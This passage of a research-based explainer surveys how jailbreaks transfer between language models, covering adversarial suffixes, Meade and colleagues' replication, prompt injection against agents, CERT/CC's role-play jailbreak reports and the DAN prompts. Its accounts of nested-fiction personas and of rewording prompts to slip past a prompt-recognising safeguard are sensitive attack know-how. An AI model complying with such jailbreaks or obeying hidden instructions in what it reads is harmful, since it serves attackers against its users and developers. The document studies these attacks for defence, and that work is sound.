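# How jailbreaks transfer from a base model to its fine-tunes, products and rivals

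## Base models, what is built on them, and what counts as transfer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer first trains it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable. This stage, called pretraining, rewards only accurate prediction and does not specifically train the model to refuse requests. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual next steps as instruction-tuning, in which the model trains on example requests with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which further training is based on people's judgements of its answers. These steps produce both a chatbot's conversational manner and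 its refusals of harmful requests.

Few organisations can afford to train a model from scratch, so most adapt one that somebody else has trained. Here, "base model" means the model that others build on, which usually already refuses harmful requests. Elsewhere, the term often means the raw text predictor before any refusal training. The provider is the organisation that trains a base model and releases or hosts it, and a deployer is an organisation that offers a product or service built on it. If many products share a base model, an input that defeats its refusals may also defeat theirs, so one discovery could expose many deployers at once.

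### Ways of building on a base model

The most thorough way to adapt a base model is full fine-tuning. The deployer continues training the base model on a smaller dataset, such as customer-service conversations or legal documents, and any of its weights may change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of additional numbers that modifies what the model computes. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), which maps part of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, found that most generative models there rely on adapters, though its examples are image generators.

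Two other methods need little or no new training. Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so that a large model fits on cheaper hardware. Merging combines the weights of several models, often fine-tunes of the same ancestor, into one. *Model Merging* (2026) puts merged models at roughly 30% of the entries on Hugging Face's ranking of open language models, but they make up a smaller share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) attributes 1.3% of 2025 downloads to merged models and 12.2% to quantised ones, in a sample of the site's most downloaded models of every kind, including image and speech models.

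Distillation can instead pass on behaviour without passing on weights, because a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A model can also inherit in both ways. Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, started from the weights of Meta's LLaMA, and Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that its training data came from ChatGPT.

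Many deployers never handle the model's weights. The provider runs the model on its own servers, and the deployer's product sends text to it and displays the reply. The deployer adds a system prompt, which is a block of standing instructions placed before the user's message, so the user controls only part of the text that reaches the model. The deployer often also adds filters, which are separate programs that can block the request or the answer. A jailbreak that gets past the model's refusals must therefore also get past any filters. The second key update of the International AI Safety Report (2025) describes a broader strategy of this kind, in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage.

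These model families can be large. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face descend from one another. One modest example, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. It had eighteen direct children, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantised copies, and only two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own. Longpre and colleagues found that three intermediaries, which mostly repackage other people's models for efficient use, accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Downloads are a rough measure of use, and they exclude the use of products built on hosted models, whose weights nobody downloads.

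Records of which models were built from which are poor. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* reports that fewer than 30% of models on the site have a listed parent, and Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's. So when someone finds a weakness in a popular base model, there may be no list of deployers to warn, and some of them may not know that it concerns them.

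### Jailbreaks, universal and transferable

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. People write many jailbreaks by hand, including role-play jailbreaks, which use ordinary language to set up a fictional persona or scenario in which the model's usual refusals seem not to apply. An adversarial suffix is a string, found by computer search and often meaningless to people, that makes a model less likely to refuse a request when an attacker appends it.

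A jailbreak can be general in two ways, which are easily confused. It is universal if it works for many different harmful requests, and transferable if it works on models other than the one on which the attacker developed it. A suffix that works for a hundred kinds of request on one model but fails on every other model is universal but not transferable. A persona that extracts one particular answer from five companies' chatbots is transferable, but nobody has shown that it is universal. Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes with both properties, using many requests and several open models, and some of the suffixes also worked on rival companies' chatbots.

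### Three routes, and what the attacker can see

Transfer involves a source model, on which the attacker develops the jailbreak, and a target model, on which the attacker uses it. Tan and colleagues sort attacks by access to the target. White-box access lets the attacker inspect the weights and internal computations, black-box access lets the attacker send requests and read the answers, and in the no-box case the attacker gets no feedback from the target while preparing the attack. The same categories can describe access to the source, and the combination of source and target access differs between transfer routes.

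On the same-weights route, two products run the same model. An attacker can experiment in one of them, or through the provider's own chat service, and then use a working prompt on the other. If the provider hosts the model, the attacker sees only its answers, not its weights or the other deployer's system prompt and filters. If the provider has released the weights, the attacker can study the whole model and can't see only what the deployer has added around it. Either way, if the prompt fails in the second product, the cause must be these additions or chance, since models often choose their words partly at random.

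The derived-weights route runs from a base model to its fine-tunes, adapted versions, merges and quantised copies. Typically, a company has fine-tuned a released model on private data and offers it as a service. In the set-up that Tan and colleagues study, the attacker has full access to the base model and knows that the target descends from it, but does not know the fine-tuning data or settings and cannot query the target. This gives the attacker less access than in most real situations, since anyone can query a public service, but also more knowledge, since there is often no public record of which base model a target descends from. Quantised copies are among the closest to the base model, because their weights are approximately the same as the base model's, changed only by rounding.

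On the unrelated-weights route, an attacker develops a jailbreak on any available model, perhaps one with open weights, and then tries it on a competitor's model. The attacker knows little or nothing about the target's architecture or training and sees at most its replies. "Unrelated" refers only to the weights. Two rival models may have been trained on much of the same internet text, and one may have been trained on the other's outputs, so a successful transfer does not show that the models have nothing in common.

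### Two success rates

Researchers report how well a jailbreak works as a percentage, and two different percentages go by similar names. Suppose an attacker has $N$ prompts, and write $J_f(x_i)=1$ if a judge counts model $f$'s answer to prompt $x_i$ as harmful, and $0$ if not. The attack success rate on one model is the share of prompts that succeed there:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_f(x_i)$$

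The transfer success rate, as Tan and colleagues define it, is the share of all the prompts that succeed on both the source $s$ and the target $t$:

$$\mathrm{TSR}(s\to t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_s(x_i)\,J_t(x_i)$$

If eight of ten prompts work on the source model and four of those eight also work on the target, the attack success rate on the source is 80% and the transfer success rate is 40%. But 50% of the prompts that worked on the source carried over, which is arguably the more natural measure of how well a successful jailbreak transfers. If one of the two prompts that failed on the source works on the target, the target's own attack success rate is 50%, while the transfer success rate stays at 40%.

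The choice of denominator matters when comparing experiments. A transfer success rate cannot exceed the attack success rate on the source model, so a weak attack scores low even if every successful prompt transfers. If two of ten prompts work on the source and both also work on the target, the rate is 20%. Jailbreaks from one source model may also appear to transfer better than those from another simply because more prompts worked on that source.

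Both rates also depend on the judge, which in Tan and colleagues' experiments is a language model that classifies answers as harmful or harmless. Both count prompts rather than compromised companies, so a transfer success rate of 40% does not mean that four in ten deployers are exposed. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, so even a low rate can leave a service open. But a high rate measured on a bare model may overstate the danger to a product whose filters would have caught the answer.

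### Earlier evidence from image classifiers

Attacks transferred between models before there were chatbots to attack. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a barely perceptible change to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it, and called such pictures adversarial examples. To test whether the necessary change depended on the particulars of one network's training, they split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into halves, trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other, and altered test images just enough to fool the first network every time.

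Those images fooled the second network, which had seen the same data, 26.2% of the time, and the third, which had seen none of it, 5.9% of the time. Random noise of about the same strength caused errors around 2.5% of the time, so the effect across separate data was real but small. When the researchers increased the alterations from 0.06 to 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, the figures rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that strength still caused errors less than 3% of the time. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this transfer to the largely linear way such networks respond to their inputs.

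An attacker could therefore develop an attack on a substitute model and use it against the original. To train the substitute, the attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) needed only the labels returned by a classifier that the company MetaMind hosted. Images that fooled the substitute also fooled MetaMind's classifier 84.24% of the time. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) reached 96.19% against a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google, after 800 queries to each. According to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), the Google service was one that customers train on their own data, not Google's ready-made vision product.

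In all these experiments the source and target had separately trained weights. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, presented at USENIX Security, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) studied targets whose weights were partly copied from the source. Companies were already building image classifiers by copying most of the layers of a public "teacher" model, adding a new final layer and training this "student" on their own pictures. Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could see the teacher in full but not the student's weights or training data. They altered a picture until the teacher's internal response to it, at a layer the student had copied, resembled its response to a picture of something else. The student's later layers receive only that layer's output, so if the match is perfect the student must give both pictures the same label, whatever those later layers have learned.

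The attack's success rate varied widely across four students. In the table, a targeted success means the student gave the altered picture the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

| Student's task | Layers kept fixed from the teacher | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1% |

These results suggest that retraining more layers protects the student, although the tasks also differed in other ways, including the amount of distortion allowed. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues followed a tutorial for PyTorch, a programming library, and fine-tuned every layer of a student, but the attack still succeeded 87.4% of the time. They suspected that training had been too short and too gentle to move the weights far from the teacher's. If so, a student's protection depends on how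 far its weights have moved, and the label "fully fine-tuned" is a poor guide to that.

Shared weights were not enough for an attack to transfer, either. The attack also had to target the part that the two models still had in common. When the researchers used a standard attack on the teacher's final labels, fewer than 0.3% of the resulting images fooled any of the students, because each student had replaced the layer that the attack exploited.

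The attacker also didn't need to know in advance which teacher a company had used. Wang and colleagues could identify the teacher from a set of candidates using a few specially made query images, at least when only the student's last layer had been retrained. They did this for a student built from Google's cloud tutorial and then attacked it with 96.5% success. A student's owner could defend it by retraining it to respond differently from its teacher. For the face classifier, this cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 92.6% to 30.87%, but it lowered accuracy by about three percentage points and took two hours of training instead of a few minutes.

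*To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020) extended attacks of this kind from images to text classifiers. A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, and a wrong label is easy to recognise. Tan and colleagues say they were the first to study systematically the separate question of whether a model that writes free text inherits its parent's failures to refuse.

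## Suffixes found on open models and tried on rival chatbots

Attacks on image classifiers had transferred between separately trained networks for about a decade before anyone showed that an automatically found attack on a chatbot's refusals could transfer too. One obstacle was that automatic searches for text that overcomes refusals had mostly failed even on the model under attack. In 2023, Zou and colleagues got a search to work on open models, then tried the resulting suffixes on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without access to those models' weights.

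### The 2023 experiment

The source models were Vicuna and Guanaco, two open chatbots, each in a 7-billion-weight and a 13-billion-weight version. The search repeatedly altered a suffix to raise the probability that the source models would begin by agreeing to the request. Zou and colleagues ran it on 25 harmful requests at once so that each suffix would work on many requests. They got two suffixes from separate runs on the Vicuna models and a third from a run on Vicuna and Guanaco together, then made a fourth by joining the three end to end.

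They then tried the suffixes on 388 requests from AdvBench that the search had not used. They had built AdvBench mostly by having an open model without refusals write variations on their own examples. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the two Claude models gave one answer to each prompt, with random variation switched off. Google's PaLM-2 gave eight varied answers, and the researchers counted a success if any of them complied. An answer complied if it made a reasonable attempt at the harmful task, though they said that deciding this might take human judgement.

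The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded on each target.

| What the target received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of the four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

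These are attack success rates on the target, not transfer success rates. People usually quote the bottom row, sometimes with slightly different numbers, because another passage of the paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. In that row, a request counts as a success for the attacker if any of four attempts worked. PaLM-2 gave eight answers to each attempt, so its result could draw on up to 32 answers per request.

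Trying several suffixes on each request helped less than it would have if the suffixes had succeeded independently. In that case, the three whose GPT-4 success rates the paper reports separately (34.5%, 29.1%, and 24.2% for the joined suffix) would together have broken about 65% of requests, even without the fourth. The measured rate was 46.9%, so the suffixes evidently tended to succeed on the same requests, while many others resisted all of them.

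That resistance was sometimes easy to overcome. One of the researchers reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then worked. The suffixes also had a success rate close to 100% on several open models that had not been used in the search, though a plain instruction to comply worked almost as well on one of these, Pythia-12B.

### Why the rates differed so much

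Zou and colleagues' best-known explanation for why GPT-3.5 was the easiest target is that they had developed their attacks on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers and so was in some sense a distilled copy of GPT-3.5. Earlier work on images had found that attacks transfer more easily between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models.

The figures support this only in part. With the better Vicuna suffix, GPT-3.5 was no more vulnerable than GPT-4, and PaLM-2 was almost as vulnerable, partly because of its eight answers. GPT-3.5 was much more vulnerable than the others only when the search included Guanaco or the researchers combined suffixes. Another comparison in the paper found that suffixes from LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a group of black-box targets. That is slightly at odds with the idea that the source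 must imitate the particular target, although an average can't show whether Claude itself became easier to attack. As a cleaner test, Zou and colleagues proposed making similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 and seeing whether attacks on those models improved, and later experiments took up the question.

Attacks on Claude 1 succeeded 2.6% of the time with suffixes found on Vicuna alone and 37.6% of the time when the search also covered Guanaco, so Claude 1 was not resistant to suffixes in general. The rate for Claude 2 stayed at or near zero throughout. This may be partly because Claude's chat interface appeared to screen requests before they reached the model, though Zou and colleagues observed no such screening when software called the model directly.

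The length of the suffix and of the search also affected the results. The joined suffix worked on 79.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% to GPT-4, which often failed to understand such a long string and asked what the user meant. During a 500-step search, success on the black-box targets rose over the first half and then began to fall, even as the suffix continued to improve slightly on the source models. Zou and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the suffix had begun to rely on quirks of the source models that the targets did not share.

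### Thirteen open models

The 2023 result led many researchers to treat these suffixes as broadly transferable. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), Meade, Patel and Reddy tested that belief on thirteen open models, whose weights and system prompts they could control. They used the same search method and combinations of source models as the 2023 work, and ran three separate searches for each combination.

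Their measure subtracts the successes that would have happened anyway:

$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR}=\max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without suffix}}\bigr)$$

A model that answers 30% of harmful requests without a suffix and 35% with one scores 5 percentage points, the difference between the two. Its plain attack success rate would be 35%, which would make it look badly compromised. Meade and colleagues averaged the difference over the three suffixes from each source. They tested each suffix on the same 25 requests used to find it, which should have made success more likely than on new requests.

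Their results divide mainly by how each developer had trained its model to refuse. Seven of the models (two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, plus Koala-7B, MPT-7B-Chat and OpenChat-3.5-7B) had been trained mainly by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model is trained to reproduce example answers. The other six (two sizes each of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama2-Chat, plus two versions of Starling-7B) had also gone through preference optimisation for safety, in which training favours the better of two or more candidate answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one form of preference optimisation, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler one.

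Suffixes found on Vicuna transferred to some extent to Guanaco-7B, Koala-7B and MPT-7B-Chat. On all six preference-optimised models, the average score was close to zero, whichever combination of models the suffixes were found on. Two other automatic attacks, one of which writes fluent text, transferred just as unevenly and did especially badly on those six models.

Most of those six were hard to break even with full access to their weights. Suffixes that Meade and colleagues optimised directly on Llama2-13B-Chat gained an average of only 4 points on that model. Early in the searches, after 100 steps, Llama2-7B-Chat and one of the Starling models still scored zero, while most of the supervised fine-tuned models they examined had reached 40 or more.

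They also fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 on answers from Llama2-7B-Chat. The resulting model refused ordinary harmful requests nearly as reliably as Llama2-7B-Chat, but a search quickly found suffixes that jailbroke it.

The one controlled comparison in the paper suggests that preference optimisation is not what protects a model. Meade and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on the same data in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning and by DPO, a form of preference optimisation, and suffixes broke both versions about equally easily. They suspect that the model or its training data was too small for DPO to work properly. Developers who use preference optimisation have often also paid people to attack their models and trained on the results, so any of these steps could explain why their models resist. OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted transfer without any preference optimisation for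 safety. Its system prompt in the tests had the same safety instructions as those of the Llama2 and Starling models, which may have helped, though the imitation of Llama2-7B-Chat had those instructions too and broke anyway.

### A family name is not a lineage

In the most striking failure, suffixes did not transfer reliably between Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat in either direction. This might reassure a reader worried about attacks passing from base models to their fine-tunes, since suffixes that don't transfer reliably between two sizes of one product seem unlikely to work after a deployer's own training.

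That inference confuses a model family with a lineage. A family is a set of models that a developer releases under one name, usually with a common design and training recipe. A lineage links models whose weights descend from one another. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report that the 7B and 13B models were trained on the same mix of public text, 2 trillion tokens each, with the same tokenizer. But Meta pretrained them separately, using 184,320 hours of processor time for the smaller and 368,640 for the larger, and neither model's weights came from the other's. Their later training also overlapped, because Meta distilled some of its largest chat model's abilities into the smaller ones.

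The two models shared a training recipe, data and a teacher, but did not inherit the same weights. The failure of suffixes to transfer between them suggests that those similarities are not enough for transfer. It leaves open what happens when a company trains Llama2-7B-Chat itself further on customer emails, since that product would start with all of that model's weights.

Even the narrower conclusion needs care, because two of the three suffixes from Llama2-13B-Chat drew no harmful answer from that model itself after a full day of searching. A suffix that fails on its source model is little evidence of whether a working one would transfer. When Meade and colleagues searched on both Llama2 models together, two of the three suffixes again failed on both.

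Another part of their study came closer to testing lineage. They tried suffixes from 21 sources on Llama2-7B-Chat, including models they had fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights Meta used for it. Even suffixes from the most successful source showed almost no transfer. These models and Llama2-7B-Chat started from the same raw text predictor, but each learned to refuse separately. A deployer who fine-tunes the finished chat model also inherits its refusals and any weaknesses in them, and researchers have tested that case separately.

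### How both results can be true

Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its original settings, including 500 search steps, 388 new requests and the best result from three suffixes. They got similar rates on Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT, but found no transfer to Llama2-7B-Chat, for which Zou and colleagues had published no transfer rate. They do not claim that the 2023 experiment was wrong. They attribute the different conclusions to the choice of models, because most of the open models targeted in 2023 had received little safety training and the later study added better-defended ones.

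The shorter searches in the repetition also failed on Llama2-7B-Chat. This answers the objection that overfitting might explain some of the failures, since the main searches averaged about 1,730 steps and Zou and colleagues had found that long searches can hurt transfer.

Differences in scoring widened the gap. Zou and colleagues' headline figures count a request as broken if any of several suffixes works, whereas Meade and colleagues' main figures are averages over suffixes. An attacker can try every suffix on a public list, so the any-of-four score is closer to the exposure of a service that allows repeated attempts. The average is a better measure of the method's reliability, which is not very high, since one search may produce a useful suffix and the next nothing. Three searches per source is a small sample for results this variable. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial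 Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), which looks for the causes of transfer, used 100 suffixes for every request, or 10,000 per source model, to get stable measurements.

The studies also judged success differently. According to Meade and colleagues, the 2023 study checked answers for stock refusal phrases, such as apologies, and counted any answer without one as a success. A confused reply can pass this check. For example, one Starling model, given a suffix and a request for help with shoplifting, agreed at first, then gave muddled advice on how to avoid theft. Meade and colleagues instead used a language model, Llama-Guard, as the judge and found that it agreed reasonably well with human ratings on 256 answers. However, Llama-Guard can mark a toxic answer as harmful even if the answer has nothing to do with the request.

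The results for GPT-4 are the hardest to reconcile. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4, where Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 29% to 35% for single short suffixes. Zou and colleagues had told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing, and expected the examples in their paper to stop working. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 against such suffixes or put a filter in front of it. A filter across all of OpenAI's models seems less likely, since the attack still worked on GPT-3.5. Nobody outside the company can easily check, which is why Meade and colleagues based their conclusions on open models.

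### Transfer to newer models

Later measurements on OpenAI's older models vary widely. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that transferred suffixes succeeded 15.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 17% on GPT-4, compared with 9% on Llama-2. Some of the GPT-4 successes may not be due to the suffix, since GPT-4 answered 8% of the 2023 requests without one. *SALSA* (2026) reports success rates of 98% and 99% on GPT-3.5 for two methods that train a model to produce new suffixes from existing ones.

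The number of attempts accounts for at least some of that difference. In the *SALSA* tests, the attacker could try 100 suffixes on each request. One of the two methods, AmpleGCG-Plus, reached 98% on GPT-3.5 but only 22% on GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model. A request counted as broken if any of its 100 suffixes worked, so the 22% score could mean as few as one success in about 450 attempts. A service that allows unlimited attempts would face the full risk suggested by that score, but the risk would be much lower for one that blocks users after a few dozen suspicious prompts.

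Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, go further and call these suffixes "model-specific", meaning that they exploit a quirk of one model and generally fail on others. The team attacked Llama3-8B and tried the resulting prompts on five other open models. The suffixes transferred much less well than prompts that a different kind of language model had generated to resemble natural text. Two of the five targets were versions of Llama3-8B that other researchers had retrained to resist attacks, so the results don't only reflect transfer between unrelated models. The same kind of search still worked on newer models when it had full access to their weights, succeeding on 39% of requests to Llama3-8B and 92% of requests to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

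The clearest evidence on the leading commercial models of 2025 comes from a related attack, prompt injection, which targets agents (language models that can use tools such as email or a bank account). The attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a calendar entry, and hopes that the agent will obey it instead of its user. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used the small open model Qwen3-4B to search for strings to place before and after the hidden instruction, then tried them unchanged on seven other models. It counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, which removes the uncertainty about judges.

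The table gives success rates in per cent. The first column is for strings tailored to one task, and the second is for strings meant to work across many tasks.

| Model | One task | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

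Hofer and colleagues selected strings that had already worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, so useless strings can't explain the low rates on other companies' models. This selection may also help explain why belonging to the same family helped the strings transfer here but not between the Llama2 models. Qwen3-32B obeyed about a quarter to a third of the injections, although it has eight times as many weights as Qwen3-4B and cannot be a fine-tune of it. Models have not necessarily learned to refuse to send an unwanted email, so these rates may not match those for harmful requests. The commercial models in the test have also since had successors.

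On this evidence, a suffix found on a small open model is unlikely to work unchanged against a leading rival's chatbot, and much more likely to work against a larger model from the same developer. Attackers do better when they can query the target. When Hofer and colleagues attacked GPT-5 directly, using only its replies, less than 5% of individual attempts succeeded, but their best method succeeded on 30% of the tasks at least once in four independent attempts. Their injections were in readable English, written by a second copy of GPT-5 that revised them in response to what the target did.

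## Role-play prompts that worked on eight chat services

People have written jailbreaks in plain English since the first popular chatbots, and they often try the same text on several companies' products. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) reported two jailbreaks that worked with nearly the same wording on most of the best-known chat services. CERT/CC, a group at Carnegie Mellon University, collects reports of software flaws, notifies the affected companies and publishes short notes.

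### Two jailbreaks and a mixed list

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211) describes a role-play jailbreak that David Kuszmar reported as "Inception". The attacker asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario, then a second one inside it where the model's usual restrictions don't apply. In the other jailbreak, which Jacob Liddle reported, the attacker asks the model how it should not reply to something, then alternates between forbidden and ordinary questions.

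The table lists the services that CERT/CC named as affected and the status that it recorded for each company.

| Service | Company | Nested fiction | Second jailbreak | Recorded status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Copilot | Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No entry |
| Claude | Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Gemini | Google | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Grok | xAI (listed as X) | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
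| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | "Not Affected" by the first, unknown for the second |
| Mistral AI | Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Meta AI | Meta | Yes | Not listed | Unknown |

Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, so the eight services are not eight independent tests. A prompt that worked on both ChatGPT and Copilot may have exploited the same weakness in the same weights. The other six companies trained their own models, so a prompt that also worked on those transferred between unrelated weights. The first jailbreak therefore worked on models from seven developers, and the second on models from six.

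Meta AI may have resisted the second jailbreak, or perhaps nobody tried it there. CERT/CC does not say which.

### Gaps in the record

CERT/CC gives no success rates, attempt counts, model versions or test dates. A service could be on the list because a jailbreak worked every time or because it worked once. Companies change their chat services often, so without versions and dates nobody can repeat the test on the same systems. CERT/CC also doesn't say whether its own staff reproduced either jailbreak.

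The claim about wording is also slightly imprecise. CERT/CC writes in one place that the jailbreaks worked with "almost the exact same syntax" and in another that the syntax was exactly the same. Both jailbreaks take several messages, and the attacker's later messages presumably depend on the model's previous answer. Most likely, a nearly fixed opening worked on every service and the attacker improvised from there.

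CERT/CC calls the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but argues that the risk is greater because they work on so many services. The machine-readable version of CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* has a blank severity score and no CVE identifier, the standard label that lets companies track one flaw across many products.

CERT/CC names DeepSeek's service as affected by both jailbreaks but lists the company as "Not Affected" by the first. DeepSeek's statement, dated 27 March 2025, explains the mismatch. The company said the model had invented the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example it received, so nothing confidential had leaked. It considered this a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving the model's protections. DeepSeek thus disputed that a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability,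 but apparently did not dispute that this one had worked.

CERT/CC records that it received no statement from the other six companies in its table, which does not include Microsoft. Yet the note's solutions section reports that various unnamed vendors had supplied statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak.

An earlier CERT/CC note makes this contradiction look less serious. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (VU#733789, January 2025) describes "Time Bandit", a jailbreak Kuszmar reported in which the attacker sets the conversation in a historical period. The note's table also records no statement from OpenAI, although the text above it quotes an OpenAI spokesperson at some length. The blank entries in April are therefore weak evidence that the companies stayed silent, but readers still can't tell from them which of the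 eight services were repaired.

In other respects the January note is much firmer. CERT/CC names the model and reports that it reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. During those tests ChatGPT removed the user's prompt for violating its policies but still answered it, so one safeguard had detected the problem without stopping the reply. OpenAI had mitigated the flaw by the time CERT/CC published the note, 45 days after notifying the company. Because only one product and one company were responsible, CERT/CC could say what had failed and who had fixed it. The April note involved eight companies, and notifying that many creates other difficulties.

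### The "Do Anything Now" persona

Neither note has the numbers needed to judge how well a role-play prompt transfers. The best early numbers come from prompts that users shared online in 2023. The most famous of these asked ChatGPT to play "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", a character free of OpenAI's rules.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. Users of those platforms had identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept refining and posting them for more than 100 days.

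The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording. The group containing the original DAN prompt and its close variants first appeared in a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and spread to other forums and Discord about a month later. The last example dates from 11 October, 276 days after the first. That span measures how long people kept posting versions of the prompt, not how long any one version worked.

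To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the eleven largest groups. They combined these 55 prompts with 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and tried each combination five times. A response counted as a success only if it answered the question. Most of the prompts were probably written for ChatGPT, since about 90% of jailbreaks on FlowGPT, a site where users must name the target model, were for GPT-3.5.

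The table gives success rates in per cent. The last two columns cover only the questions about illegal activity.

| Model | All topics, no jailbreak | All topics, average prompt | All topics, best prompt | Illegal activity, no jailbreak | Illegal activity, average prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 | 5.3 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4 | 44.2 | 68.5 | 99.9 | 1.3 | 54.4 |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8 | 55.5 | 91.0 | 12.7 | 49.3 |
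| ChatGLM | 59.7 | 68.1 | 97.3 | 11.3 | 46.8 |
| Vicuna | 47.7 | 65.6 | 95.0 | 6.7 | 52.6 |
| Dolly | 85.7 | 87.0 | 93.9 | 77.3 | 77.2 |

Across all topics, the average prompt raised the success rate by 27.5 percentage points on GPT-3.5 but by less than 3 on Google's PaLM 2. This apparently poor transfer is partly due to the topics, which include political lobbying and financial advice. Most of the models discussed these freely without a jailbreak, and some personas made a model refuse questions it would normally have answered. The questions about illegal activity are a better test, because five of the six models usually refused them. On those questions, the average prompt raised the success rate to around 50% on all five, including PaLM 2 and ChatGLM, a model from the Chinese company ZhipuAI. The sixth model, Dolly, an open model from Databricks, rarely refused them even without a jailbreak.

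The column for the best prompt needs more caution, because it combines results from different prompts across the six models. The best results on GPT-4, Vicuna and Dolly came from a group of prompts that demand profanity, and the best on PaLM 2 came from a group that combines several tricks. Five individual prompts exceeded 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but OpenAI made both models.

The prompts later became much less effective on GPT-3.5. Their average success rate was 68.5% on OpenAI's March 2023 version and 67.1% on the June version, but fell to 10.3% on the November version. The success rate without a jailbreak stayed between 41% and 42%, so OpenAI had not simply made the model more cautious about the topics of the requests. The November version also refused to add one and one when the request was placed inside one of the old prompts. Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard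 that recognised the prompts themselves.

If so, it recognised them mainly by their wording. When the researchers put random typing errors into 10% of the words, the best success rate on the November version rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Translating the prompts into Chinese and back, or asking a language model to rephrase them, also made many of them work again. It usually took fewer than ten rewordings to beat the original prompt's score. OpenAI had blocked most of the circulating texts, but an attacker who understood the idea behind them could still use it in different words.

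### One text for every model, or one idea

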